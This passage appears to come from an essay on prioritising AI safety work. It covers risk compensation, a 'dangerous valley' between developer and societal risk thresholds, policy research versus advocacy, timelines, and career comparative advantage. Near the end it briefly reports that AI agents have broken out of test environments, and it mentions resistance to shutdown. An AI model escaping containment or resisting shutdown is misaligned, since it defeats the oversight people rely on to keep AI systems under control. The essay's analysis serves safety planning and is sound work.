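The most doubtful assumption is that more capability is always worth having. Without it, safety work increases the danger at first but later reduces it, as the last column shows. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, so there would be few crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight safer, and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

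A commenter on Trammell's post also objected that developers were hardly holding back for safety's sake, so they had no restraint to relax. That is less true now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models. A technique that solved the problems behind those decisions would probably have led to an earlier release. Trammell still expects risk compensation to offset only some of the safety gain in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond and people are safer in the meantime.

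Developers may also take risks that society wouldn't accept, because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $50 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. The developer gains from releasing the model if the risk is below 20%. If users also gained $90 billion from the model, society should accept a risk of only about 1%. A technique that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would therefore lead the developer to release a model that is still too dangerous for society. Guest and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds a "dangerous valley".

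Research could eventually get an AI model across the valley by lowering its risk to below 1%. Until then, a regulator could block its release. In Trammell's model, a limit on capability would also help, because once the developer reached the limit, all further safety work would make people safer. Researchers can reduce the problem themselves by working on AI models that developers will release anyway. They can also develop tests that reveal danger, which may make developers more cautious.

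### Is policy research enough?

Policy research and advocacy are different kinds of work, though people often group them together. Policy researchers study which rules would work and draft them. Advocates use lobbying, campaigns and publicity to try to get legislators to pass those rules. In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens covered 34 areas of AI safety work, identified 77 organisations, and concluded that communication and advocacy for putting policies into practice were neglected.

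The stalled bills in Congress support this, since another report on why audits matter would probably help them less than a few more committed votes. Good drafting is still valuable. The bill to ban superintelligence, for example, has overly broad definitions.

Policy research is easier to judge than advocacy. Other specialists can check whether a proposed audit would detect a fault. But when a bill passes, dozens of groups may claim credit, and a failed campaign may still have been a reasonable gamble. Karam Kang estimated in 2016 that lobbying on American energy policy had very little effect on whether a measure passed, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130% because the measures were worth so much to them. AI advocacy could be worthwhile for the same reason, but AI companies can lobby too, with far more money.

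Advocacy also has drawbacks that research mostly avoids. American charities can spend only a limited share of their budgets on lobbying, so some campaigns need donations that aren't tax-deductible. A campaign that makes AI safety look like one party's cause could lose the other party's votes for years. An advocate who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen may make people less willing to listen to other advocates.

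For *Expert Survey*, researchers asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety research on importance and tractability. Tests for dangerous abilities and better oversight of AI agents were among the most promising. The survey didn't cover governance, so it can't show whether any technical work should come first or how to divide resources between the two. Regulators also need tests for dangerous abilities, so work on them would be useful whichever comes first.

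### What would change the ranking?

If dangerous AI may arrive within two years, work that people can use immediately should come first. This includes repairing faults in current models, improving monitoring and agreeing who may order a shutdown. A new treaty or a basic theory of how models think would probably come too late. With 15 years to prepare, governments could build inspection systems and train regulators, and researchers could attempt more ambitious methods. Nobody knows which situation we are in. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher recommends a range of work that would be useful whether human-level AI arrives next year or after 2040.

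The value of extra technical research also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, companies will probably solve it as they improve their products, and the main dangers will be misuse, war and concentrated power. If it is nearly impossible, extra research will achieve little, and governments should focus on preventing anyone from building superintelligence. Extra research is most valuable between these extremes, where it could turn a likely failure into a success. A commenter on the essay for effective altruists argued that alignment had proved easier than people expected, because chatbots followed instructions and didn't resist being switched off. The agents that have since broken out of test environments weaken that argument.

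AI agents can already correct some failures cheaply when they have a test to improve against, so human researchers can contribute more by inventing tests and checking the agents' work. If agents could do a year's safety research in a month, a one-month delay in AI development would achieve much more, and laws that could secure such a delay would be more valuable. But legislators can't pass laws 12 times as fast, so people who want such laws should work on them before research speeds up.

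Someone sure of the overall ranking might still have good reason not to follow it in their own career. Suppose an engineer could do 10 units of technical work a year or 2 units of policy work, while a former congressional aide could do 1 or 6. If a unit of policy work is worth two units of technical work, policy is the higher priority, but the engineer still does more good in technical work (10, against 4 in policy), while the aide does more in policy (12 against 1).

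The engineer might do better still by testing models for a government, since regulators have so few technical experts. Someone who already works for a frontier developer may be able to get colleagues to adopt a technique that outsiders could only publish. Donors can pay either the engineer or the aide, so they have more reason to follow the overall ranking.
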